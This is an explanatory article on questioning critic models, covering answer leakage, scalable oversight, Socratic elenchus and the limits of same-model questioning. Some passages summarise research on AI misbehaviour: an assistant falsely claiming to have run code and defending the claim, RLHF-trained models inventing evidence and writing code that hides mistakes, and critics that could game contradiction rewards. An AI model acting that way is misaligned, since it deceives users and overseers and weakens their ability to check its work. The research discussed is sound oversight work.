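# Questioning critic models: improving an AI model's answers by asking it questions

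## What a questioning critic is and what it is for

A questioning critic is an AI model that examines another model's answer by asking questions about it. It does not state what is wrong with the answer or supply a better one. In nearly all current work, both models are large language models, the kind of system behind chat assistants. The pattern dates back at least to the Socratic elenchus, in which a questioner refutes a claim using only the answers of the person who holds it. *Prompting Large Language Models With the Socratic Method* (Chang, 2023) was an early attempt to turn that practice into instructions for a language model.

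The method involves up to three parties. The generator writes the answer and may revise it. The critic reads the answer and responds to it. The judge, who may be a person or another model, decides which answer to accept. The judge often knows less about the task than the generator and critic do. One model can fill more than one role if it receives different instructions for each.

### One wrong answer and four ways to challenge it

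Suppose a shop raises a price by 20% and then cuts it by 20%, and someone asks a generator what has happened to the price. The generator answers that it is unchanged. This is an easy mistake to make, since the two percentages look as if they should cancel. But the cut applies to the higher price. A price of 100 rises to 120, then loses 24, and ends at 96. A critic could respond in at least four ways:

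- with a stated critique: "It falls 4%, since 1.2 × 0.8 = 0.96."
- with a question that leaks the answer: "Isn't 1.2 × 0.8 equal to 0.96, so that the price falls by 4%?"
- with an open question: "What is the price after each step if it starts at 100?"
- with a contentless challenge: "Are you sure?"

The stated critique identifies the error and supplies the correction, so the generator only has to copy the correction. The leaking question has the same content with a question mark at the end, so requiring the critic to ask only questions does not by itself stop it from telling the generator the answer. Answer leakage is the degree to which a question gives away the correction it should elicit. Even the open question leaks a little, because the choice of a round starting price and the words "each step" steer the generator towards the right calculation. Still, the generator has to do the arithmetic,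 and if it replies "120, then 96" it has contradicted its own claim. "Are you sure?" would fit any answer to any problem, so it doesn't indicate which part of the answer is in doubt.

Leakage is hard to catch automatically. In *Feedback Friction*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave a feedback model the correct answers to a set of problems, with worked solutions where these existed, and told it to help a second model without revealing the answer. They used a filter to blank out the final answer wherever it appeared in full, but it left the intermediate steps alone. In the price example, such a filter would remove "4%" but leave "1.2 × 0.8", which gives away most of the solution. This suited their experiment, which tested how a model responds to nearly ideal feedback, but it would spoil an experiment on whether a question can draw out a correction that the generator was able to make for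 itself. They also tested a much poorer form of feedback, the sentence "The answer is wrong!" Like "Are you sure?", it doesn't locate the error, but it does state that there is one, so a generator can reasonably treat the two quite differently.

### The loop of draft, challenge, answer and revision

A short algorithm covers most systems of this kind:

1. The generator reads the task and drafts an answer.
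2. The critic reads the task and the current answer, and either asks a question or signals that it has none.
3. A respondent, usually the generator, answers the question.
4. The generator reads the question and the reply, and keeps or revises its answer.
5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat until a stopping rule applies.
6. The judge accepts or rejects the answer that remains.

A system for schoolteachers comes close to the plainest form of this. In *Reflecting in the Reflection* (Holub, Ryymin and Alves, 2026), a generator drafts a discussion question for pupils of about 13 to 15 who are learning how the internet works, so the "answer" being examined is itself a question. The critic asks exactly one question per turn, adapted from stems such as "What assumptions are you making?", and may not rewrite the draft. The generator replies by revising the draft and briefly explaining the changes, which merges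 steps 3 and 4.

Other systems leave out some of these steps. *LM vs LM* (Cohen, Hamri and colleagues, 2023) describes a cross-examination with no revision step. The critic receives a factual claim made by the generator, asks the generator questions about it, follows up for at most five turns, and then rules the claim correct or incorrect. In the paper's example, the claim is that Hera is the Greek god of marriage. When the critic asks who the Greek god of marriage is, the generator names Hymenaeus, and the critic rejects the original claim.

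Within the loop, a designer has several choices to make, and they matter more than they may seem to.

The critic can be a copy of the generator, which is easy to set up, but a copy may share the generator's blind spots. For example, if both assume that a percentage increase and an equal percentage decrease cancel out, the critic won't question that assumption. In *RedDebate*, Asad, Obadinma and colleagues (2025) noticed that models discussing how to respond to requests for harmful material seldom revised their responses unless something challenged them directly, so they added a separate questioning agent to the group. The questioner can also be a person, such as a user who presses a chatbot on a doubtful claim.

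The generator is the natural choice to answer the critic's questions, but it may simply defend what it has already written. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) gives an example in which an assistant falsely claimed to have run some code and stuck to the claim when the user asked about it. The paper proposes a separate "observer" role, which runs on the same underlying network as the assistant but is trained only to be accurate about what the assistant does. The assistant doesn't see the observer's exchanges, so they cannot influence what it writes next. The questions in that paper concern a model's conduct rather than its arithmetic, but in both cases it is similarly hard to get an honest answer from the model that wrote the original response.

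A related choice is what the respondent sees. Cohen and colleagues show the generator its own claim and the earlier rounds of questioning. A generator that sees its claim "the price is unchanged" could answer the open question with "120, then 100" to stay consistent with that claim. In isolated answering, a copy of the model answers the question without the context that could push it towards a consistent answer. In this example, the copy would see only the starting price and the two changes, so it would have no earlier claim to match. However, a copy that cannot see the original answer cannot explain what a phrase in it meant.

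In the systems built by Holub and colleagues and by Cohen and colleagues, the critic also judges the answer after the questioning. This avoids the need for a separate judge, but a critic that missed an error while asking questions will probably miss it again when judging the answer. For this reason, Asad and colleagues keep their evaluator separate from the models in the discussion. If every participant holds the same mistaken belief, none of them can correct the others.

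Experiments can use an answer key in place of the judge, but this limits what they can measure. Jiang and colleagues send an answer back for another attempt only if the key marks it wrong, and they stop when an answer is right or after ten attempts. Accuracy therefore cannot fall. This design can measure the fix rate (the share of wrong answers that become right) but not the harm rate (the share of right answers that become wrong). In real use, a critic has no answer key, so it will question right answers as well as wrong ones.

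The last element is the stopping rule, which may be a limit on the number of rounds or a signal from the critic. In the schoolteachers' system, the critic ends the exchange with the fixed phrase "Great question!" *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) gives a stricter rule for a person questioning a more capable model. The person accepts the model's claim once enough checks have passed, rejects it as soon as one check fails, and rejects it by default if the rounds run out.

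The choice of how many checks are "enough" involves a tradeoff. Each further check makes a false claim less likely to survive but a true claim more likely to be rejected, so more questioning is not always safer. Suppose, for illustration, that each check independently has a 50% chance of exposing a false claim. A false claim then has about a 3% chance of surviving five checks and a 0.1% chance of surviving ten. But suppose also that 5% of checks on a true claim go wrong, because the model replies badly or the person makes a mistake. A true claim then has about a 77% chance of surviving five checks and only a 60% chance of surviving ten.

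### Detection, repair and supervision

People build critics to do at least three different jobs, which discussions often fail to distinguish. Detection means determining whether an answer contains an error. Repair means correcting a wrong answer. Supervision means helping a judge make a sound decision about the work of a model more capable than the judge.

*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) draws much of this distinction in its training tasks. One task takes a question and an answer and returns a yes or no on whether the answer has a flaw. Another takes the same inputs and returns a description of the flaw. A third takes the question, the answer and the description, and returns a new answer. The paper separately studies whether the description helps a human evaluator.

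The jobs also need different measurements. For detection, Cohen and colleagues report precision, the share of rejected claims that are wrong, and recall, the share of wrong claims that the critic rejects. Repair needs both the fix rate and the harm rate, since a method that corrects ten answers and spoils twelve leaves more answers wrong than before. Supervision is measured by how often the judge decides correctly with help, compared with how often the same judge does so without it.

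A critic can succeed at one of these jobs and fail at another. In the price example, the critic may ask the open question and get the reply "120, then 96", which shows that the original answer is wrong, while the generator still repeats that the price is unchanged. The critic has detected the error, but there has been no uptake, because the generator has not acted on the critic's correct point. A critic can also detect an error and then hinder the repair. *Critique-RL* (2025), a paper on training critics that state their criticisms, attributes one wrong revision to a critic that spotted the original mistake but suggested a poor fix.

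Repair can also happen without detection. "Are you sure?" may lead the generator to redo the sum and get 96, even though the critic did not detect an error. Neither detection nor repair guarantees supervision. A judge who is unsure about percentages sees "unchanged" in the first draft and "falls 4%" in the second, each with a confident explanation, and has no particular reason to trust the second. But a judge who notices that 96 is less than 100 can reject the first answer even if the generator never corrects it.

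The word "debate" adds to the confusion because it has two meanings. In AI safety, it usually means a supervision method in which two models argue for opposing answers before a judge. Other researchers use it for several models that discuss a problem and then vote, in the hope of a more accurate answer. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) has to distinguish the two before explaining what it tests.

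### Why supervision is a problem of its own

Scalable oversight is the study of how to supervise AI work that the supervisor could not reliably check unaided, such as the work of a more capable model. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, describe the problem as supervising systems that may be better than people at most of the skills a task requires. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) compares this with an older definition, from 2016, which is about making good use of limited human attention. Under the older definition, the supervisor could check any given answer but lacks the time to check them all, whereas under the newer one extra time might not help. Questioning has been one of the field's methods from early on. Bowman and colleagues list questioning an unreliable assistant for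 consistency among the simplest things a non-expert can do with it. Written critiques of a model's work are another method. Most of this remains research, and *Comprehension Audits* finds no documented case of a leading AI company using such protocols in production.

Questioning a model's answers matters more if wrong answers often look right, and the way developers train models gives reason to expect that they will. In the standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and the developer adjusts the first model to earn high predicted ratings. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, distinguish three things that this process tends to blur: whether an answer is correct, whether a person with limited time approves of it, and whether the second model predicts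 that approval. Training rewards the predicted approval. When that differs from correctness, a model can gain by becoming more persuasive without becoming more accurate, even if nobody intends this. After such training, Wen and colleagues found that the model picked out or invented evidence for wrong answers to questions about a long text. On programming problems, it wrote code that was harder to read and contained fewer of the mistakes people usually look for.

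Scoring rules add to the problem. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that most tests reward a guess over an admission of uncertainty, as a school exam does when a blank earns nothing, so models learn to state guesses as facts. A judge can then infer very little from a confident tone about whether an answer is correct.

Zhang and colleagues point out that a model's explanation of its answer can be plausible without describing how the model reached it. A judge can use a reply that it is able to check. In their example, a conference organiser is checking a schedule for clashes. The organiser picks one of the schedule's requirements at random, such as a certain speaker being free at a certain hour, asks the model about it, and compares the reply with fixed records. If the schedule breaks at least one of its J requirements, this check has at least a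 1/J chance of exposing the problem, however fluent the model is. Questions that only seek clarification can guide the next check, but they do not count as evidence under the paper's rules.

By this standard, the four responses to the pricing mistake look rather different than they did as aids to the generator. The stated critique is useful to a judge who can multiply 1.2 by 0.8, but any other judge has only one model's claim against another's. "Are you sure?" yields a yes or a no, which the judge cannot check. The open question yields 120 and 96, which a judge can check one step at a time by adding a fifth of 100 to 100 and then subtracting a fifth of 120 from 120.

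## Socratic elenchus: refuting a claim from its holder's own answers

When the generator in the price example replies "120, then 96", it supplies the evidence against its own claim that the price is unchanged, without the critic asserting anything. Plato's early dialogues, written in the fourth century BC, show Socrates questioning people with a reputation for wisdom in much the same way, usually about a moral question such as what courage is. Scholars usually call this method elenchus, the Latin form of the Greek *elenchos*, which means refutation.

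### The standard form

The modern discussion starts from an article by the classicist Gregory Vlastos, "The Socratic Elenchus" (1983). Wolfsdorf (2020), in *Socratic Philosophizing*, surveys the quarter-century of argument that followed it. In outline, Vlastos's account goes like this:

1. The answerer asserts a thesis, p, which Socrates thinks is false.
2. Socrates gets the answerer to agree to further premises, q and r.
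3. Socrates argues from q and r, and offers no argument for them.
4. The answerer agrees that q and r together entail not-p.
5. Socrates declares that p is false.

Plato's *Laches* has a clear example. Socrates asks Laches, an Athenian general, what courage is. Laches first says that it is standing one's ground against the enemy, but he has to admit that some cavalry fight bravely while retreating. He then proposes that courage is "a certain endurance of the soul". In the translation on Perseus, an online library of classical texts, the refutation of this second answer runs as follows:

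- (p) Courage is endurance of the soul.
- (1) Courage is one of the noblest qualities.
- (2) Endurance joined with folly is hurtful and mischievous.
- (3) Nothing hurtful and mischievous is noble.
- (4) So foolish endurance is not noble (from 2 and 3).
- (5) So foolish endurance is not courage (from 1 and 4), and p is false as it stands.

Laches accepts every step. But Socrates wouldn't strictly qualify as a questioning critic. He says at the start that he doubts Laches can regard all endurance as courage, and most of his questions contain the premise he wants, so Laches has little to do but say yes. By the standard of the price example, these questions leak heavily. Socrates does leave Laches to decide whether he believes each premise.

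### Why give up p?

After this refutation the two men try a narrower thesis, that courage is wise endurance. When Socrates asks about particular cases, Laches says that a soldier who holds out against a stronger force is more courageous than an opponent who knows that help is coming, and that someone who dives into a well without skill is more courageous than an expert diver. He also agrees that the unskilled diver's endurance is more foolish than the expert's. Socrates reminds him that they have already called foolish endurance base and courage noble, and Laches gives up the definition.

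It isn't obvious that Laches should drop the definition of courage as wise endurance. He has now agreed that courage is noble, that foolish endurance is base, and that the diver's foolish endurance is courage. Those three claims conflict even without the definition. A more natural way to resolve the conflict would be to say that the diver is reckless and not brave. Later in the Perseus text, another general, Nicias, says more or less this when he describes many of the acts that most people call courageous as rash.

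Vlastos called this difficulty the problem of the elenchus. The argument shows that p, q and r cannot all be true, but logic alone does not show that p is the false one. The problem hardly arises in the price example, because anyone can check 120 and 96 without relying on the generator. It does arise in Cohen and colleagues' system, where the critic rejected the generator's original claim about Hera. The inconsistency alone counted equally against the later reply, Hymenaeus.

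Vlastos's solution was to credit Socrates with two background assumptions, from which a third follows:

- (A) Anyone who has a false moral belief also has true beliefs that entail its negation.
- (B) Socrates' own moral beliefs are consistent.
- (C) So all of Socrates' moral beliefs are true.

Suppose Socrates had a false moral belief. By (A), he would also have true beliefs that contradict it, but (B) rules out such an inconsistency. His moral beliefs must therefore be true, including q and r, so p must be false. If the answerer withdraws q instead of p, (A) implies that they hold other beliefs that contradict p, which Socrates can look for. His evidence for (A) and (B) is his record in past arguments.

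Few scholars accepted this. As Wolfsdorf recounts, Richard Kraut replied in the same volume that every argument has some premises it doesn't prove, so Socrates needs no special guarantee and can start from premises that seem compelling. Vlastos then conceded that (A) has support in only one dialogue, the *Gorgias*. He now said that in other dialogues Socrates picks premises so reasonable, and so entrenched in the answerer's thinking, that the answerer is unlikely to take them back.

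Thomas Brickhouse and Nicholas Smith raised two objections in 1984 that seem harder to answer. First, Socrates could have learned from past refutations only that people's beliefs were inconsistent, not which beliefs were true, so those refutations cannot support (A), which is a claim about true beliefs. Second, (C) does not follow, because (B) covers only moral beliefs, whereas the true beliefs in (A) may be about anything. Suppose a doctor believes that one should never poison a patient and that one should treat fevers with hemlock. These moral beliefs conflict only when we add the fact that hemlock is a poison, which is not a moral belief. So a person's moral beliefs could be consistent with each other even though one of them is false.

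The philosopher Donald Davidson was more hopeful in *Plato's Philosopher*, an essay inspired by Vlastos's article. He grants that, viewed logically, the elenchus only exposes inconsistency. He adds that making one's beliefs consistent can as easily reduce one's knowledge as increase it, since one may discard a true belief and keep a false one. Yet he thinks that Plato eventually regained confidence in the elenchus as a way to reach truth through consistency.

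That requires something like (A), and Davidson's own philosophy offers a reason to accept it that doesn't depend on Socrates' track record. In "A Coherence Theory of Truth and Knowledge" (1983), he argued that we cannot interpret people as having beliefs at all unless we take most of those beliefs to be true. If he is right, anyone who holds a false belief also holds many true ones, and the false belief will often conflict with some of them. This is weaker than Vlastos's "always", because a false belief about an isolated matter, such as the year of an obscure treaty, might never conflict with the person's other beliefs.

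Hugh Benson responded by denying that Socrates is trying to refute p. Benson (2009) argues in *Socratic Method* that Socrates requires only that the answerer believe a premise. But the answerer believes p too, so Socrates has no grounds for ranking q and r above p, and he can conclude only that the answerer's beliefs are inconsistent. The inconsistency still shows that the answerer lacks the knowledge he claims, because someone who really knew what courage is would have consistent beliefs about it. The main evidence against Benson is the *Gorgias*, where Socrates speaks of having proved his view, though Benson regards that dialogue as untypical.

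Benson's version suits a questioning critic fairly well, whether or not it is the right reading of Plato. A critic that draws out two incompatible replies may be unable to determine which is wrong, but it can still report that the generator's answers on this subject are not reliable enough to accept on their own. A judge can then look for evidence elsewhere.

Brickhouse and Smith later gave the elenchus a more constructive role, provided that Socrates repeats it. In a 1991 paper, they argued that questioning reveals which of a person's beliefs are deepest, and that people then discard the shallower ones. They recognized that questioning makes a person worse if the deeper belief is the false one. On their reading, Socrates trusts that people's deepest moral beliefs are right because, in his experience, those who start out disagreeing with him end up agreeing. But a widely shared mistake would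 also produce this convergence.

By 2002 the same two scholars had come to doubt that "the Socratic elenchus" existed. They thought Socrates had no special technique and argued as anyone does who is trying to argue well. In *Does Socrates Have a Method*, O'Connor reviewed the collection in which they wrote this and found a "No" to the title question in all twelve essays. Benson disagrees, pointing to the form that recurs whenever Socrates examines someone's claim to wisdom. The dispute matters little to a designer of critic models, since the five steps are definite enough to follow even if Socrates often did something else.

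### Saying what one believes, and running out of answers

Socrates usually insists that the answerer say only what he believes. When Laches asks what else anyone could say about the well-diver, Socrates replies that there is nothing else, if Laches thinks so, and Laches says he does. In another dialogue, the sophist Protagoras offers to grant a premise for the sake of argument, and Socrates angrily refuses. Davidson calls the rule surprising, because one can show that a set of propositions is inconsistent even if nobody believes any of them.

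Vlastos explained that the elenchus has two aims. Socrates wants to discover how people should live and whether this particular person is living that way. A premise the answerer grants out of politeness is useless for the second aim. It also weakens the argument, since the answerer can withdraw it without giving up a belief.

Benson adds that the answerer must recognise a belief as his own before Socrates will argue from it. It isn't enough for the questioner to see that the belief follows from other things the answerer accepts. In the *Gorgias*, Socrates tells a young man named Polus that he already believes it is better to suffer injustice than to commit it, meaning that this follows from Polus's other beliefs. Polus flatly denies it, and Socrates doesn't use it as a premise until he has taken Polus through the steps.

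An answerer who has given up p and has nothing to replace it with is in what the Greeks called aporia, the state of being at a loss. Laches is vexed that he cannot say what he thinks, and he feels that he knows what courage is but that it has slipped away from him. He says that he and Socrates could also have been evasive to avoid seeming to contradict themselves, as he accuses Nicias of doing. He thinks this would make some sense in a law court but none in a conversation like theirs.

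Aporia is supposed to be useful because people don't look for knowledge they think they already have, but in Plato's dialogues it seldom works. By Benson's count, Socrates examines 21 people who claim some kind of wisdom. He refutes every claim, but only seven of the 21 accept that they are ignorant. The others revise their answer, try a new one, or say that they know but cannot put it into words. Some give way to another speaker, and Euthyphro, who has claimed to be an expert on piety, leaves. Exposing a contradiction was often not enough to make the answerer act on it, and researchers now measure this kind of uptake in language models.

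### Two neighbours: maieutics and eristic

Maieutics, from the Greek for midwifery, means drawing out knowledge that the answerer has but cannot yet express. The image comes from Plato's *Theaetetus*, where Socrates says he has no wisdom of his own and only helps others give birth to theirs. Maieutics begins with someone struggling to produce a claim, unlike the elenchus, which begins with a confident one. The two still overlap, since in the translation hosted by Perseids, Socrates says the greatest thing about his art is its power to test whether the offspring is genuine or a "mere image".

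In Plato's *Meno*, an elenchus leads to a correct answer. Socrates draws a square with sides of 2 feet, and so an area of 4, and asks an uneducated slave boy how to draw a square with twice the area. The boy says that its sides should be twice as long. Under questioning, he works out that sides of 4 give an area of 16, when he needed 8. He tries 3, gets 9, and admits that he doesn't know, so the elenchus ends in aporia. Socrates then draws the diagonals himself and asks about the square they form, and the boy counts its area as 8. Plato presents this as the boy recovering knowledge he already had, but a sceptic will say that the drawing gave most of the answer away. Answer leakage matters because the same dispute arises whenever a model corrects itself after a suggestive question.

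Eristic is questioning in order to win. In Plato's *Euthydemus*, two brothers practise it on a boy called Cleinias. One asks him whether the wise or the ignorant learn, and the other whispers to Socrates that they will refute the boy whichever he says. Cleinias chooses the wise. The first brother gets him to agree that people who are learning something do not yet know it, so the ignorant must be the ones who learn. The second brother then asks which pupils learned what the schoolmaster dictated. Cleinias says the clever ones did, which means the wise learn after all. The trick works because the Greek verb for "learn" can also mean "understand".

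This looks like an elenchus, since the answerer asserts p, accepts some premises and ends up with not-p. But the contradiction lies in the wording, not in anything Cleinias believes, and the brothers would have refuted the opposite answer just as happily. If a developer rewards an AI critic for every contradiction it extracts, the critic can get as much reward for exploiting an ambiguous word as for finding a real error.

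Aristotle wrote manuals for this kind of contest, with advice for both sides. In the *Topics* he tells questioners to hide their intended conclusion, for instance by asking for the premises out of order. This has a legitimate use, even though it resembles eristic, because an answerer who can see where the questions lead may adjust his replies to protect his thesis. Isolated answering addresses the same problem in a different way.

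Aristotle tells answerers to point out ambiguity when they notice it, which would have saved Cleinias from being refuted. He also tells them to grant only premises that are more plausible than the conclusion the questioner wants. If p is implausible to begin with, following this rule partly solves Vlastos's problem. The premises are more credible than not-p, and not-p is more credible than p, so the answerer should drop p.

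### What a language model would have to be like

Socrates has to make assumptions about the people he questions if his questioning is to lead towards better views. *The Strangeness of Socrates*, a London Review of Books review of a book by Vlastos, identifies three: people start from fairly reasonable beliefs, they answer honestly, and the views they change to are more reasonable than the ones they gave up. None of these is safe to assume of a language model, so it helps to ask separately whether a model has stable commitments, answers sincerely and recognises a contradiction.

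A researcher can partly measure how stable a model's commitments are by asking the same question many times. A model usually generates text with some randomness, so its answer can change from run to run, and rewording the question can have a similar effect. If a generator answers "unchanged" in 19 runs out of 20, it seems reasonable to treat that as its view. If it does so in 11 out of 20, a contradictory reply may show only that it was guessing. Human answerers are not perfectly stable either; Benson describes Laches' ideas about courage as confused and indefinite. But Laches would have remembered his earlier answers if Socrates had started again, while a researcher can restart the conversation with a model that has no memory of it as often as the budget allows.

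Sincerity is harder to establish. A person's reply is sincere if it matches what they believe, but it is less clear what a model's reply should match. We can at least identify pressures that distort the reply. A model may answer to fit what it has already written, as with the assistant that falsely claimed to have run some code. It may also give way to what the questioner seems to want, even when it was right. Isolated answering removes the first pressure, but the copy that answers never asserted p, so the exchange no longer refutes anyone in Socrates' sense. It shows that two runs of one model disagree, which on Benson's view of knowledge is still a reason to distrust both.

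The last condition, recognising a contradiction, is probably the easiest for current models when the two statements are short and close together. Any capable model should see that 96 is not 100. It may be harder in a long exchange, where the conflicting statements can be far apart. The critic or the judge can detect the contradiction, but to repair the answer, the generator has to recognise it too, choose correctly which statement to abandon, and revise the answer accordingly.

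A model could meet all of these conditions and still be wrong. Brickhouse and Smith give the example of two beliefs, that Socrates is married to Xanthippe and that Socrates can fly, which are consistent although the second is false. A model that learned a common misconception from thousands of documents may also have learned the claims that support it, and so could answer every question without contradicting itself. Davidson's argument gives some reason to hope that this is rare in people, but experiments are needed to show how closely consistency tracks truth in models.

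### Chang's templates

Chang worked with GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, and turned several Socratic methods, including the elenchus, into prompt templates that together form a procedure for assessing a written argument. The model is first asked to find a document's conclusion and the reasons for it. In the stage labelled "elenchus", it is asked what evidence supports each reason and whether that evidence is a theory, an opinion, a statistic or a claim from another source. If it is a claim from another source, the procedure is repeated on that source. Finally, the model rates the strength of the argument and the credibility of its sources, each from 1 to 10.

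In the paper's pilot example, the document is a paragraph arguing for regulating advertising to children. GPT-3 finds three reasons and gives each a pair of ratings out of 10. The first reason gets 8 and 8, and the other two each get 9 and 9. Chang converts the ratings to fractions, multiplies each pair and averages the results (0.64, 0.81 and 0.81) to get a score of 75%. GPT-3 also produces a counterargument, that such rules would be hard to put into practice, but rates it only 6 and 6, and the procedure dismisses it.

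This is a sensible checklist for a critical reader, but it lacks most of the elenchus. The thesis belongs to the paragraph's author, not GPT-3, so nobody is defending their own belief and the rule of sincerity doesn't apply. No step derives not-p from premises the answerer has granted. Ratings replace that derivation, and they come from the same model that found the reasons. The procedure also always ends in a score, so it has no equivalent of aporia.

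Other parts of the paper come closer to an elenchus. Chang suggests asking one question in several wordings to see whether the answers conflict, which tests whether the model's commitments are stable. He also describes a template for labelling two sentences as paraphrase, entailment or contradiction. Together, these could form the core of a real elenchus, but the pilot uses neither to refute a claim and does not measure whether the templates catch errors.

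Chang also argues that the method should work better on models than on people, because a model has no emotions to hurt. On Brickhouse and Smith's account, this lack of emotion would also be a drawback, because the shame of being caught in a contradiction is part of what moves a person to correct it. A generator feels no shame, so only its training or instructions can make it revise.

Hashemi Tonekaboni and Soleymani (2026), in *Socratic Method Revisited*, avoid some of these difficulties by having the AI ask the questions and a person answer them. Their system uses separate software agents for elenchus, aporia, maieutics and the final synthesis. The elenchus agent looks for inconsistencies in the person's answers, and the person decides whether they matter.

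## How a question differs from a stated criticism

The generator can accept or reject a stated critique such as "It falls 4%", because the critique is either true or false. A question such as "What is the price after each step if it starts at 100?" is neither, so the generator has to respond by producing an answer of its own.

### What a question does

A question and a stated criticism both direct the generator's attention. Here both point to the sequence of price changes, so the generator is more likely to recheck its arithmetic than its wording. But the generator can reply to the criticism with "You're right, it falls 4%" without having worked anything out, whereas answering the question with "120, then 96" commits it to a claim of its own.

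A critic can ask a question without knowing the answer, because the generator has to work it out. If the generator cannot do the calculation, the question will not help it, but a correct stated criticism still would. If the critic wrongly states that the price rises 4%, a generator that accepts this will repeat the mistake, while a badly chosen question may only waste a turn.

However, most questions have presuppositions, which are claims that must be true for the question to have a direct answer. "What is the price after each step?" presupposes that the price changes in steps, which is given in the task. "Why did you leave out the second step?" presupposes that the generator left it out, which is a criticism the critic has made without defending it.

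### Sorting questions by what they ask for and what they give away

The same wrong answer can prompt quite different requests:

| The question asks for | Example, for the claim that the price is unchanged |
|---|---|
| A definition | Does "unchanged" mean equal to the price before the rise? |
| An assumption | Which price is the 20% cut a percentage of? |
| Evidence | What calculation shows that the price is unchanged? |
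| A consequence | Would a 100% rise followed by a 100% cut also leave the price unchanged? |
| A measurement | What does the till charge after both changes? |

The question about a consequence is the closest to an elenchus. A price of 100 that rises by 100% and then falls by 100% ends at zero, so a generator that relied on equal percentages cancelling has to give up that rule. The definition question would not reveal the error here, but it would help with a vaguer claim. The measurement question differs from the others because someone has to go and look to answer it. *The Reasoning Trap* (Shin, 2026) uses a similar list of six types: clarification, assumptions, evidence, counterexamples, implications, and questions about the reasoning as a whole.

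None of this determines how much a question gives away. For that, a scale from AI tutoring is useful, since a tutor that reveals the solution can no longer find out whether the student would have reached it. Kadir (2026), in *Auditable Release Control for Pedagogical Leakage in LLM Tutors*, defines five levels of disclosure. Applied to the price example, they look like this:

- **Level 0**, ask for the next step and supply no numbers or method: "What would you work out first?"
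- **Level 1**, point to a subgoal or a distinction: "Which price is the 20% cut a percentage of?"
- **Level 2**, state a concept without applying it: "A percentage is always a percentage of something. Does that affect your answer?"
- **Level 3**, name a procedure and leave the generator to carry it out: "What is 1.2 × 0.8?"
- **Level 4**, give the worked answer: "Isn't 1.2 × 0.8 equal to 0.96, so that the price falls by 4%?"

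On this scale, the open question about a starting price of 100 belongs near level 3 because it more or less prescribes the method. Kadir wrote the levels to define what a tutor may reveal, so they don't measure helpfulness exactly. In this example, the distinction at level 1 probably helps more than the concept at level 2.

Grading questions one at a time can also miss leakage that builds up across several questions. "What is 20% of 100?", "What is 20% of 120?" and "What is 120 minus 24?" each reveal little, but together they lay out the whole solution. In tutoring, *Leaks by Installments* (2026) addresses this by tracking everything the tutor has revealed about a problem and judging how much of the solution the learner could reconstruct from it.

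Automatic checks remain unreliable. Kadir tuned a rule-based checker until it classified 200 test cases perfectly, then tried it on 200 new cases that included disguised leaks. It caught none of the 100 leaks in the new cases. A model that read the whole transcript and the reference solution caught 83.

### Three hard cases

"Since when is 20% of 120 equal to 20?" is phrased as a question, but the critic expects no answer, and the generator can identify the error from the wording. A reasonable test is whether any reply would change what the critic does next. If none would, an experiment should count the question as a stated criticism.

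A question with a false presupposition is harder to handle. Suppose the generator has correctly answered that the price falls 4%, and the critic asks, "How would you correct your second step?" Any direct reply has to change something that was right. *Improving Socratic Question Generation using Data Augmentation and Preference Optimization* (2024) treats a related kind of question as invalid, the "premature" question, which prompts a programming student to fix the code before finding the bug. A critic can reduce the risk by presupposing only what is already in the task or the answer. Allowing the generator to reject a question instead of answering it also helps.

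The third case is a question that only someone who knew the answer would ask. "What is 1.2 × 0.8?" contains no claim and presupposes nothing controversial, but a critic that believed a 20% rise and a 20% fall cancel out would have no reason to ask it. The choice of question therefore conveys information. If a proof has eight steps and an informed critic asks about the sixth, that choice can convey up to three bits (log₂ 8), enough to identify the faulty step. Even "Are you sure?" conveys that the answer is wrong if the critic asks it only after wrong answers.

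Leakage therefore depends on the critic's policy as well as its wording. *Designing an AI Agent That Does Not Tutor* (Cho, 2026) describes an agent that questions physics students without teaching them. Its policy is meant to hide whether they are right: after every answer, it quotes the student's own words and asks about a changed case. The agent still revealed its verdict through praise, the length of its replies and how quickly it moved on. Listing forbidden phrases of praise in its instructions produced more praise. Only the eighth version passed Cho's scripted checks, and no real students have used it.

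Whether an informed question is a problem depends on the purpose. A user who wants the right price should welcome "What is 1.2 × 0.8?", but a researcher who wants to know whether the generator could have corrected itself should count the question as outside help.

### The argument that copies of one model cannot help each other

Many systems use the same model as critic and generator, so the critic has no extra knowledge to leak. There is a serious argument that questioning is then pointless:

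1. The critic and the generator are copies of one model, so neither knows anything that the other does not.
2. They read the evidence once, at the start, and every later message depends only on the messages before it.
3. Rewriting a text cannot restore information about the evidence that the text has lost.
4. When the copies update on each other's answers, their expected chance of being right stays the same.
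5. So we should not expect questioning between copies to improve an answer.

The second and third premises come from Shin, and the fourth comes from *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025). Both papers mainly study debate, in which several models discuss a problem. Shin's extension to other closed forms of reasoning, such as self-critique, is a conjecture.

Shin's result rests on the data processing inequality, a standard theorem of information theory. Suppose a company report shows which of four quarters had the highest sales. If all four were equally likely beforehand, this is two bits of information. A first draft says only that sales peaked in the first half of the year, which keeps one bit. A model that sees the draft but not the report can rewrite it a hundred times and still have only an even chance of naming the right quarter. In symbols, if E is the evidence and Oₜ is the text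 after round t, then

I(E; Oₜ₊₁) ≤ I(E; Oₜ),

where I is mutual information, the average amount by which learning one thing reduces uncertainty about the other. The limit can be very tight. If the models keep nothing but a true-or-false verdict, that verdict carries at most one bit about the evidence, however long the evidence was.

Shin lists four conditions for the bound: the copies share their parameters, they receive the evidence only once, each round depends only on the one before, and the system treats the copies symmetrically when it combines their outputs. The bound follows from the second and third alone. Shin also says that a round always loses some information when it merges different texts into one, as a vote does. This is slightly too strong, because merging two texts that carry the same information about the evidence loses none of it.

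Choi and colleagues reach their result by a different route, using a model that resembles an urn of coloured balls. Suppose five copies each start with three balls for the right answer and two for a wrong one, so that each has a 60% chance of answering correctly. After all five answer, each copy adds one ball to its urn for every answer given, including its own. On average three of the five answers are right, which makes six balls out of ten, so the chance stays at 60%. If all five are right, it rises to 80%, and if all five are wrong, it falls to 30%. A quantity whose expected next value equals its present value, such as a gambler's money in a fair game, is called a martingale.

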